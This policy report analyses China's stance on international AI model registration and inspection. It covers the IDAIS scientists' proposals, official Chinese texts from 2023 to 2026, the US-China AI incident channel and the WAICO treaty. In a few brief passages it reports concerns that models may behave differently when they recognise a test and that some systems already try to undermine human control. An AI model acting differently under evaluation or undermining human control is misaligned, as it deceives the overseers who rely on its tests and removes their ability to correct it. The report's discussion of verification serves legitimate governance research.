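Chinese experts who connect domestic and international rules base their case for a global system more on the limits of national regulation than on China's experience with it. Zeng and colleagues cite the 2023 generative AI measures and the labelling rules as examples of China's efforts to prevent risks. But they argue that no country can control AI effectively alone, because data, algorithms and models cross borders, and that no country can stay out of the problem.

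Zhou thinks China needs to regulate AI domestically partly so that it can help shape the global rules. This view is compatible with joining an international register, but mainly one whose terms China had helped to write.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the most direct case for outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that rivals should verify each other's claims without waiting for political trust, as the Cold War powers did with satellites and inspections. Modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing a model's weights or data. Systems can also keep records of which model ran and what it did, in a form that is hard to alter unnoticed. Dong wants independent and continuous checks, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises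 a test.

Dong does not mention filing or registers, but with these methods a state could declare a model and let others confirm certain facts about it without handing it over. That would reduce one of the main drawbacks of foreign inspection, although the methods are still at an early stage.

In the same article, Dong raises an objection that could apply to the IDAIS proposals. Dong complains that American institutions wrote most of the standards for judging American frontier models, and that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" now also serve to protect selected companies and control access to markets. The Venice statement relies on safety cases and capability thresholds, and suggests market access as an incentive. Fu Ying signed it while she was director of the centre where Dong works, so experts at the same institution can disagree about this language. Dong wants Chinese,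 American and other scientists to design the checks together, which suggests that Dong objects to American control of the standards rather than to verification itself.

### From advice to policy

The Chinese signatories have had access to officials. According to IDAIS, senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing statement when the scientists presented it in 2024. The scientists again presented their conclusions to senior officials after the Shanghai meeting. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that around the same time Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the Shanghai statement, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Chen spoke of jointly building a global governance framework for AI. These contacts suggest that Beijing does not consider the scientists' ideas unacceptable, but the accounts do not mention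 any official agreeing to a register.

Zhang Ya-Qin has claimed a more direct influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as references for their policies. He was a founder of the dialogues and gave no example. The best candidate is TC260's first Framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting. It called for registration above a capability threshold, which is close to what the scientists had asked for. But TC260 adopted only the domestic part of their proposal, and it could have found the idea elsewhere, since other governments were also discussing thresholds at the time.

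Experts can sign a statement without committing their institution to its views. Two members of the AI institute at CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, signed the Shanghai statement, which warned that some systems already try to undermine human control. Four months later, according to AI Safety in China, a CAICT report gave loss of control from more advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The report does not strictly contradict the statement, but it is much less urgent.

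The World Internet Conference report had a similarly limited reception. AI Safety in China suggests that the report could influence the CAC, which organises the conference, but notes that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not discuss its safety.

The Venice plan would also require China to decide which body represents it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading institutions launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A central government official has confirmed that its founders had government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the association has leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence. The association could meet foreign safety authorities and discuss common standards. But the CAC holds the filings,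 and it would have to change its rules before China could commit to registering models by capability.

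## China's official proposals for global AI governance, 2023 to 2026

The Chinese government has not taken up its scientists' idea of an international register. It set out its position on global AI governance in four main texts between October 2023 and July 2026. It does not propose in any of them to record AI models with an outside body, tell other states about new models or let foreigners inspect a developer. It raised testing in three of the four, and its proposals on testing became more international over time.

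| Text | Testing | Sharing information | International bodies | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | A system based on risk levels | Exchange on governance and best practices | UN discussion of an institution to govern AI | Suppliers of AI respect other countries' sovereignty and laws |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | A risk testing system; platforms for recognising each other's safety assessments | Information on AI safety risks and threats | A UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue | Respect for sovereignty and for differences in development |
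| Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | None, though Xi calls for monitoring and early warning | None | The UN and WAICO | The word does not occur |
| Position paper on cyber governance, July 2026 | Global standards and a global system for large models | Experience and mutual learning | A UN forum on cybersecurity | "Digital sovereignty"; each country chooses its own path |

### The 2023 Initiative and its "international institution"

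Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme. Within a week, China's mission to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General with its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson's public statement that the Initiative "draws up blueprints" for international discussions and rule-making. This suggests the Initiative is a first draft of the rules China would like.

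China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) makes eleven proposals. The fifth calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different rules for different tiers and categories of AI. The initiative also calls for developers to build technology that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". The ministry did not specify who would do the testing or reviewing, or whether the system would be national or international.

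The Initiative includes grading by tier and category, which was already part of the 2022 algorithm rules, so it drew on some domestic practice. It does not include filing, although the algorithm registry was more than a year old and the generative AI measures had taken effect two months earlier. If officials had seen filing as something to offer other countries, the Initiative would have been an obvious place to propose it. The omission counts against the familiarity claim, but only modestly, because large-model filing was still new.

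In the last and most far-reaching sentence, China expresses support for discussions at the UN on establishing "an international institution to govern AI", which would coordinate work on major issues of development, security and governance. On its own, the phrase could describe anything from a conference secretariat to an AI counterpart of the IAEA. China committed itself only to supporting discussions, and coordination was the only function it named.

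This is mostly compatible with China's insistence, here and in later texts, that countries may govern AI in their own way, because the institution would probably work by consensus. In the ninth proposal, China asks for "consensus-based decision-making" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Consensus normally means that a decision passes only if no participant objects, so China could join such an institution, help write its rules and block any reporting duty it disliked. The two positions would conflict only if the institution could check what China declared or refuse approval to a Chinese model, and China has proposed neither power.

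The phrase is also missing from three later texts, the Action Plan, Xi's speech and the position paper. By 2025 China was backing two UN bodies with narrower tasks and had proposed its own organisation, WAICO. China may have decided that a UN regulator was unrealistic, or may never have wanted one.

### Mutual recognition in the 2025 Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, addresses safety in the tenth of its thirteen points. That point calls for a system of risk testing and evaluation, sharing of information about AI safety risks and threats, and an emergency response to them. It also proposes exploring "traceability management systems for AI services" to prevent misuse. The authorities would need some record of a service to trace it, so this is probably the closest the four texts come to proposing a register. China did not say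 that the records would leave the country.

The twelfth point is more useful for international oversight. China lists "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" among the steps that leading AI countries should take. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. For example, a Malaysian regulator would rely on a Chinese laboratory's test of a Chinese model.

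Such a platform would involve more disclosure than a shared list of names. The second regulator would want to know what the laboratory tested, how, and with what result, and would need some reason to trust the laboratory. China could provide the test details in a state declaration. To establish trust, it might have to let foreign experts observe a test or assess the testers, though not necessarily examine a model themselves. The current filing tests would be a poor starting point because they include political questions.

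The Action Plan's standing is uncertain. Concordia AI pointed out that it came from the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, rather than from the central government, and that it names no agency to carry it out. The foreign ministry published the full text on its website, so it is more than a conference document. But it does not identify which Chinese ministry a foreign government should contact to discuss mutual recognition.

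### Shanghai and New York, July 2026

A year later Xi opened the same conference himself. In *Full text*, the official English version of his speech (Xi, 2026), he called for the monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems that TC260 later wrote into its Framework, and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He did not say whether countries would run these systems separately or jointly, and he did not mention testing. He also asked governments to bring their AI rules and standards closer together, and wanted a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon.

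Xi was much more specific about aid than about safety, for which he gave no numbers or deadlines. He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars, open AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system.

The speech's omission of the word "sovereignty" is weak evidence that China's position has softened, even though TC260 dropped a similar phrase from its Framework two months later. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the text of the conference's closing document, lists respect for sovereignty among WAICO's principles. Five days after the speech, the foreign ministry devoted a section to sovereignty in a paper for the UN.

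The Chair's Statement also goes further than Xi on two points. It supports crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, which would require governments to share some information with each other. It also directly asks the world's leading AI companies to put the necessary guardrails on their models and deploy them safely, but provides no authority to check whether they comply.

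The UN paper was for the first plenary meeting of a new forum on information technology security, held in New York that same week. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains both the strongest language on sovereignty and the most international proposal on testing. The ministry declares that all countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing AI, and to choose which AI products they use. A few paragraphs later, it asks countries to promote "global standards and system for testing and assessing the risk levels" of large models.

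The main change on testing since 2023 is the addition of "global". A global standard need not threaten any country's control, because each country could apply it at home, as national laboratories do with many product standards. A global *system* is harder to interpret, because it could mean either a network of national testers using the same methods or a central body that tests models itself. The paper does not specify which, and only a central body would give outsiders a role in checking Chinese models.

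The system may also be narrower than it looks. The Global Times article *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) describes it as covering the *cybersecurity* risk levels of large models. That scope would fit a paper about cybersecurity and suit Beijing, which was itself worried about American models that can find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure. It would leave out biological weapons and most of what safety researchers mean by loss of control.

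The same month, on 17 July, the CAC and other parties proposed a Global Cooperation Initiative on mutual trust, interconnection and interoperability between AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert. Agents that deal with one another across borders would probably need some way to identify themselves, and a common register could provide one. However, the initiative's declared subject is how agents work together, not how governments keep track of the models behind them.

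### Three meanings of sovereignty

In *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents digital sovereignty as a new principle and the next step after "cyber sovereignty", which China had already promoted for the internet. Whether the new principle would prevent China from joining an international register depends on which of three meanings "sovereignty" has here.

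China is fully committed to preventing foreign interference through AI. The Initiative requires anyone who supplies AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". This wording leaves room for the content controls in China's own filing tests, since a foreign chatbot that discussed forbidden subjects would be breaking local law. The position paper adds non-interference in internal affairs and a ban on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

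**An equal say in making rules.** China calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" in the Initiative, and repeats the demand in similar words at the 2026 conference. In the position paper, it rejects "small-circle governance" and says no country should impose rules on others unilaterally. These principles would rule out the US-led body that an OpenAI executive suggested in May 2026.

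None of the four texts states that only Chinese authorities may examine AI developers, models and data centres in China. The closest passage, on the right to choose one's own path, does not mention foreign inspectors and in context is mainly about technology and trade. It appears next to a line that no country "should be forced to take sides", and the following paragraph criticises technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements. The likely targets are American export controls and pressure on third countries not to buy Chinese technology.

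The texts therefore commit China to the first two meanings and leave the third open. This weakens the strict version of the sovereignty claim, because China has had several chances to rule out AI inspection and has not done so. China might still refuse inspection, however. Nobody had formally proposed it to China, so China did not need to state an objection. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to keep inspectors out could also stretch the principle of non-interference to cover inspection.

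In law, consent to inspection need not conflict with sovereignty at all. States accept inspectors by signing treaties, and the power to sign a treaty is part of being sovereign. What China's wording does affect is the terms on which it could sign:

- Shared lists and state declarations are compatible with all three meanings, provided other countries submit the same information.
- Checked declarations are compatible with the first two if every country with comparable models faces the same checks. A scheme that inspected Chinese laboratories but relied on audits by American companies' own contractors would breach "equal rules".
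- International licensing is very hard to reconcile with a right to choose one's own path, even if China had an equal vote in the licensing body.

The same wording creates a problem for the IDAIS scientists' idea of tying market access to compliance. In the Initiative, China opposes "unilateral coercive measures" and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. It would probably describe a trade penalty in those terms unless the penalty came from the UN or another body in which China had a real say.

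### China in the UN's AI bodies and at the summits

China's conduct in international meetings fits its preference for forums with equal membership and few powers. In November 2023, two weeks after publishing the Initiative, it signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit, alongside the United States. The signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries should deal with them together. The declaration did not create a register or require reporting. China's signature still matters because the meeting was Western-led and addressed the dangers of frontier AI, and China did not treat that subject as an excuse for interference.

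Later summits did not produce stronger commitments. In February 2026, China and the United States were among 86 countries that signed a declaration in New Delhi. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that critics found the declaration too generic and that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI.

At the UN, China has put most of its effort into capacity-building, which means helping developing countries to build and use AI. Basu (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment essay *China's Pivot on Global AI*, describes a 2024 General Assembly resolution, sponsored by China and adopted by consensus, that linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a Group of Friends on capacity-building, which brings together eighty countries and UN entities. In a speech in Shanghai, transcribed by the UN,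 Secretary-General António Guterres credited China with helping to advance the resolution and said that more than twenty countries, including China, had nominated centres for a new UN network on AI capacity-building.

China has also backed the UN's two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Action Plan calls for their "early operation", and the Chair's Statement of 2026 repeats the support. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the panel as a group of 40 experts who provide scientific assessments, and the dialogue as a platform for governments to exchange views on policy. The dialogue first met in July 2026, in Geneva, and discussed the panel's preliminary findings.

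Neither body collects declarations from governments or tests models. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* includes the programme for Geneva, which gave governments time to share their priorities, best practices and lessons learned. China could describe its filing system there without handing over any files. Supporting these bodies requires little of Beijing, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a reporting duty. The panel could still help prepare for such a duty. If its experts agreed on how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities, governments would have the common threshold that a register needs.

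### The incident channel with the United States

China's talks with the United States are the closest it has come to telling another government about its AI. Two governments can exchange warnings and testing methods without founding an organisation or agreeing on what counts as a frontier model.

The talks grew out of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance (Fortune, 2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press report *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026). China's official news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal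 left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

It accepted within the week. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with a round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both agreements to Chinese and foreign readers, so both sides have publicly acknowledged the deal.

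There is less evidence for cooperation on testing. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech a week before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. The September statements did not mention testing. Exchanging practices also need not involve sharing results, since American and Chinese officials could explain to each other how they test for cyberattack skills without revealing how any model scored.

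On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each side can decide that an embarrassing failure did not require one.

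An incident warning is a partial state declaration on the scale of four forms. China would report an event only to the United States, after it had happened, and the United States would have no right to check the report. China would not have to say beforehand which models exist. That makes the arrangement easier to accept than a register but less useful, since US officials might receive a warning about a model they had never heard of.

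China would also have to learn of the incident first. That is least certain for models still in the laboratory, because the filing rules largely exempt them and TC260's advice to report safety incidents is not binding. If Beijing wanted the channel to work for more than public chatbots, it would have an incentive to require laboratories to report incidents, which would give it some of the records an international register needs.

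How much credit Beijing deserves is open to dispute. The idea was American, and some observers, including McGuire, doubted that China would engage seriously. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations written before a Trump–Xi summit, he predicted that Beijing would "not negotiate in good faith on AI safety" and recommended a narrow dialogue combined with pressure through export controls. The September agreement does not refute him, because China has only agreed to set up a channel and may not use it when it has bad news to report. But China accepted a form of disclosure to its main rival without publicly obtaining any relief from chip controls. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave little detail.

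The United States did not press for much more than the alert system. ChinaTechNews reports that when Trump agreed to it, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The talks therefore don't show how China would respond to a serious American proposal for registration or inspection.

### Safety cooperation or rule-making power

MIRI reads China's statements as showing a consistent willingness to engage. In its memo, it cites Xi's remarks on loss of control, the Initiative's support for an international institution and statements by other senior officials. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the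 stop button" and that AI needed evaluation over its "entire life cycle". Such evaluation would include work inside laboratories, which the filing rules do not cover.

More recent statements take the same position. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who responded in September to warnings from American AI researchers by saying that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

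Sceptics think China uses the language of governance to pursue other aims. Basu argues that Beijing wants to spread a state-centred model of technology and that it favours the UN partly because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, expect the spread of Chinese standards to make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete.

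Where the key passages appear favours the sceptics. The sentence about an international institution ends the Initiative's eleventh proposal, which is about giving developing countries a stronger voice. MIRI's quotation omits that context with an ellipsis, which joins the sentence to an earlier proposal about technology for preventing AI risks. The Action Plan lists mutual recognition of safety assessments under capacity-building, alongside joint laboratories and training courses. Mutual recognition would also have the effect Wong and Fedasiuk describe, since a Chinese company whose safety certificate was valid abroad could enter foreign markets more cheaply.

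The sceptical reading explains the rest less well. A government interested only in exports would gain little by warning about loss of control, which might frighten customers. It would not need to ask for global testing of large models, a field in which Chinese laboratories are behind. Wanting to shape the rules would not explain why China agreed to warn the United States about its own incidents either. Basu's strongest claims are about motives, but a government that wants influence over the rules and is also worried about the technology could say the same things.

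MIRI's more limited claim, that China is willing to talk about coordination, is well supported. Its quotations cannot establish that China is willing to report, because the officials it cites almost never say who would do the monitoring or evaluating. Their statements are therefore compatible with a system in which every country monitors only itself. This vagueness is not unique to China, as the New Delhi declaration showed.

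China's interest in rule-making power also need not lead it to oppose registration. Chinese officials object to rules that a few countries write and others must follow, so they would object to a register designed in Washington. They would have less reason to object to a reporting duty that China itself had drafted in an organisation headquartered in Shanghai.

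## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only international AI body that China has had the chance to design itself. China proposed it, will host it in Shanghai and was the first state to ratify its founding treaty. Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, calls it a project "devised and so far executed by one state". WAICO is therefore the clearest evidence of what Beijing wants from an international AI organisation when it is not responding to someone else's draft.

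### From a proposal to 38 signatories

Premier Li Qiang announced the plan for the organization at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the body would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability, and offer training, research partnerships and open-source models. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that Shanghai was the provisional choice of headquarters.

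For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026, China was stepping up its preparations (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). On 16 July, 29 states, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with the UN Secretary-General present. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

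According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. A 38th state had joined by mid-August, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

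SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 signatories. It counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no member of the European Union or the G7. Most signatories have limited technological capabilities, so a register confined to WAICO's members would contain mostly Chinese models.

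The organisation does not yet fully exist in law, because Article 15 of the Agreement requires three ratifications before it enters into force. China's legislature approved the Agreement on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that China was the first to ratify. The Agreement therefore still needed two more ratifications, and Xinhua quoted Guo as still speaking of the "preparatory process". ChinaTechNews wrote in August that WAICO had set up a secretariat in Shanghai, but that can only be a preparatory office until the Agreement is in force.

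### What the Agreement provides

Magliveras goes through most of the articles that matter for oversight.

| Article | What it provides | Relevance to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Four purposes: human-centred AI for all, wider cooperation, a narrower AI divide, and a joint response to AI risks | Safety is one of the shared aims |
| 3 | A limit to civilian AI, and six functions | No function involves testing, reporting or inspection |
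| 5 and 6 | A Council that takes decisions, and a Secretariat | There is no inspectorate, but the Council can create subsidiary bodies |
| 7 | Decisions by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote | A single member cannot block a vote |
| 9 | Funding from members' dues, other contributions and paid projects | Companies may contribute if the Council approves |
| 10 | Membership open to all states, with the Council's approval | Applicants do not have to meet any safety standard |
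| 15 | Entry into force after three ratifications | The body could begin work with very few members |
| 17 | Withdrawal with at least a year's notice | A state can leave if it dislikes a new duty |

None of these articles creates a register of models, a duty to report, a right to inspect or a sanction. The only firm duty Magliveras describes is to pay annual contributions, which a state still owes after it withdraws. His commentary is a summary and does not discuss Articles 1, 4, 8, 11 to 14 or 16. One of those could contain a minor duty to supply information. They are unlikely to contain inspection powers, because Magliveras is interested in whether WAICO could regulate AI and would very likely have mentioned such powers.

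Chinese officials have also played down any idea of control. Shortly after the signing, Xinhua described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation and assured governments that membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. This wording still allows constraints that members consider necessary, but the assurance was clearly meant to attract states, and a reporting duty would have made it harder to attract them.

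Article 2, which sets out WAICO's purposes, commits members to addressing AI risks together, but none of the six functions in Article 3 is specifically about risk. The functions are to match supply with demand among members, build capacity, align rules and standards, cooperate on science and open-source technology, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations. Any work on loss of control would have to come under one of these headings. The three priorities that Xinhua reports for WAICO are capacity-building, practical industrial cooperation and support for the UN, and none of these is specifically about risk either.

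Because WAICO is limited to civilian AI, any register it created later would be too. A government could leave out a model that its armed forces had developed, and a general-purpose model that both companies and soldiers use would be hard to classify.

### How the Council votes

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when at least two thirds of all members attend the session. Members first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a decision needs the support of two thirds of the members "present and voting".

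Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 signatories could pass a decision, and that one vote would be enough in an organisation of three members. Both figures appear to come from rounding down two thirds of the quorum. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and two thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision needs 14 votes. With three members the quorum is two, and two thirds of two is 1.3, so a decision needs both votes.

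| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

These numbers assume that nobody abstains. Many organisations do not count an abstaining member as voting. If WAICO's Council adopts that rule, one of two members could decide a matter alone, but only if the other abstained. Magliveras's wider concern is still fair, because an organisation with three members would be close to a private arrangement, and nobody knows how quickly the other signatories will ratify.

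The voting rule matters for the sovereignty claim because China gave up the power to block decisions alone. In its 2023 Initiative, China asked for consensus-based decisions, which would let it block any reporting duty it disliked, but under Article 7 other members could outvote it. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, China would need 12 allies to stop a proposal. Magliveras mentions no extra votes or veto for the host.

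In practice the risk to China is small. The members are states that chose to join an organisation China had proposed, and many of them hope for Chinese training and technology. The Council also has few powers against anyone. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but he does not identify an article that gives the Council this power. He also describes its work on rules with the verbs "align" and "coordinate", which suggest persuasion. China could also leave after a year's notice. It has accepted that it could lose a vote, but not yet a vote on anything that would open its laboratories to outsiders.

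### How much the omissions prove

WAICO largely fits the sovereignty claim. If familiarity with domestic filing had made Beijing want a similar system abroad, the Agreement should contain at least a modest reporting duty, but Magliveras's account describes none. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, discussed China's 2025 proposal and argued for a stronger WAICO that would harmonise safety standards, help transfer technology and monitor compliance. The signed Agreement includes something like the first two but no monitoring.

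A more innocent explanation is that reporting may have been left out because it did not suit the members WAICO was meant to attract, whatever China thinks of reporting in general. TNW reports that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. Those countries mostly want access to AI, and a government with no advanced models of its own has little to register.

This explains the lack of inspection better than the lack of any exchange of records. Members could have agreed to send each other the lists of AI services that they already publish. This would have taken China almost no effort and let smaller states see which Chinese products had passed regulatory review at home. Article 3 includes sharing best practices, so China could still offer its lists voluntarily. But China did not take the opportunity to make even that a commitment, which is stronger evidence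 against the familiarity claim than the lack of inspection is.

### How filing could spread through common standards

The only part of the Agreement that could spread Chinese filing to other countries is the function of aligning governance rules and technical standards. Similar wording appears elsewhere in Chinese diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which that organisation's members agree to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty". TC260 used a similar phrase in version 3.0 of its Framework. Coordination does not involve an outside authority in either text.

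At least some members take the standards work seriously. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions and omits training. Six RCC members signed the Agreement. Chinese officials, by contrast, put capacity-building first.

Suppose WAICO's members decided to adopt a common filing template. The Council would set up a working group, which might propose that every public chatbot have an entry listing the developer's name, the product's purpose, the underlying model, the sources of its training data, and the standard used to test it. The Council would recommend the template, and each government would then have to write it into its own rules.

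A Chinese company would file its chatbot with the CAC as it does now. To enter Kazakhstan, it would show its filing number to the Kazakh regulator, which would accept the technical part of the file and add the product to its own list. The regulator might still test the chatbot's answers in Kazakh or on locally sensitive subjects. A Kazakh company that built an application on a Chinese model could use a shorter form and cite the model's CAC number, much as Chinese companies do when they register an application.

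Recognition would be harder in the other direction. The CAC is very unlikely to let a Kazakh official decide whether a product's answers about Chinese history are acceptable. It could accept the Kazakh record of who made the model and what data went into it, and then run its own content tests. Mutual recognition would therefore probably cover the facts in a filing but not the judgement that a product is fit for public use.

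The arrangement could take any of the four forms, depending on what members added to the template.

| What members agree | Form of international registration |
|---|---|
| Each regulator uses the template, publishes its list and accepts the facts in other members' filings | Shared national lists |
| Each government must also send its entries to the Secretariat, which can ask questions | State declarations |
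| Experts working for WAICO test a sample of the models or visit their developers | Checked declarations |
| A model needs the Council's approval before release | International licensing |

Only the first fits the Agreement as Magliveras describes it. The second would need a new commitment from members, though the Secretariat could run it with a small staff. Checking declarations would require a power to monitor compliance. The post on Völkerrechtsblog proposed such a power, but the articles Magliveras summarises do not provide it. Licensing would also require a veto over models.

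Even the first form would favour China. It is likely to export far more models to other members than it imports from them, so they would rely on its filings more than it would rely on theirs. A regulator that relied on a Chinese filing would give up part of its own check, while the CAC would give up very little. A ministry with few AI specialists could still benefit, since the alternative may be no check at all. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice.

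The template would also have the same gaps as Chinese filing unless members changed what triggers a filing. A rule based on public services would miss models still in the laboratory and give a poor record of open-weight models, which spread without any company launching a service. Users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, according to ChinaTechNews, and developers made over 300,000 derivative models from them. A capability threshold, like the one TC260 recommended in 2024, would be more useful for safety.

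The template would also not cover American models, except where their makers offered them in a member state. Magliveras doubts that states with their own regulatory systems, such as those of the European Union, will ever be interested in joining. The United States may also discourage others from joining. ChinaTechNews describes a draft State Department letter that warns the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI against "duplicative initiatives". The draft does not name China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it by mid-August. Xinhua stressed in July that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with others. The Council can also admit non-member states as observers, so American or European officials could follow the standards work without their countries joining.

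### The CAC at home and diplomats abroad

Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that the CAC would concentrate on its domestic system while the new organisation represented China abroad. The first half has held up fairly well. The CAC has kept adding to its lists, began a campaign against unfiled AI applications in April 2026 and guided the work on the next version of the Framework. Diplomats have handled WAICO. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the Agreement, an assistant foreign minister received most of the later signatories, and the ministry's spokesperson announced the ratification. The official accounts of these events do not mention the CAC. The CAC still does some international work, however. It helped to launch an initiative on cooperation between AI agents the day after the signing, and it still organises the World Internet Conference.

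The second half looks weaker. Since July the foreign ministry has presented China's position on digital sovereignty to the UN, and Beijing has negotiated the AI incident channel directly with Washington. WAICO played no visible part in either. It could not have played a large part because the Agreement was not in force, and even once it is, the Council will have to speak for all the members. WAICO may become the place where China works on AI with developing countries, while the foreign ministry and China's leaders deal with the United States directly.

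This division would make it harder to turn WAICO's standards into a register. Chinese diplomats could support a common template in the Council, but it would have no effect in China until the CAC revised its own forms. The articles Magliveras describes give the other members no power to require that revision.

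## Chemical and nuclear inspections in China

WAICO's founding agreement apparently gives no one the right to inspect anything. China has nonetheless accepted foreign inspectors under two older treaty regimes, one for chemicals and one for nuclear material. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had made 710 on-site inspections in China by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The IAEA applies safeguards, its system for checking nuclear material, at some Chinese nuclear facilities. Both bodies compare what a government has declared with what their inspectors find.

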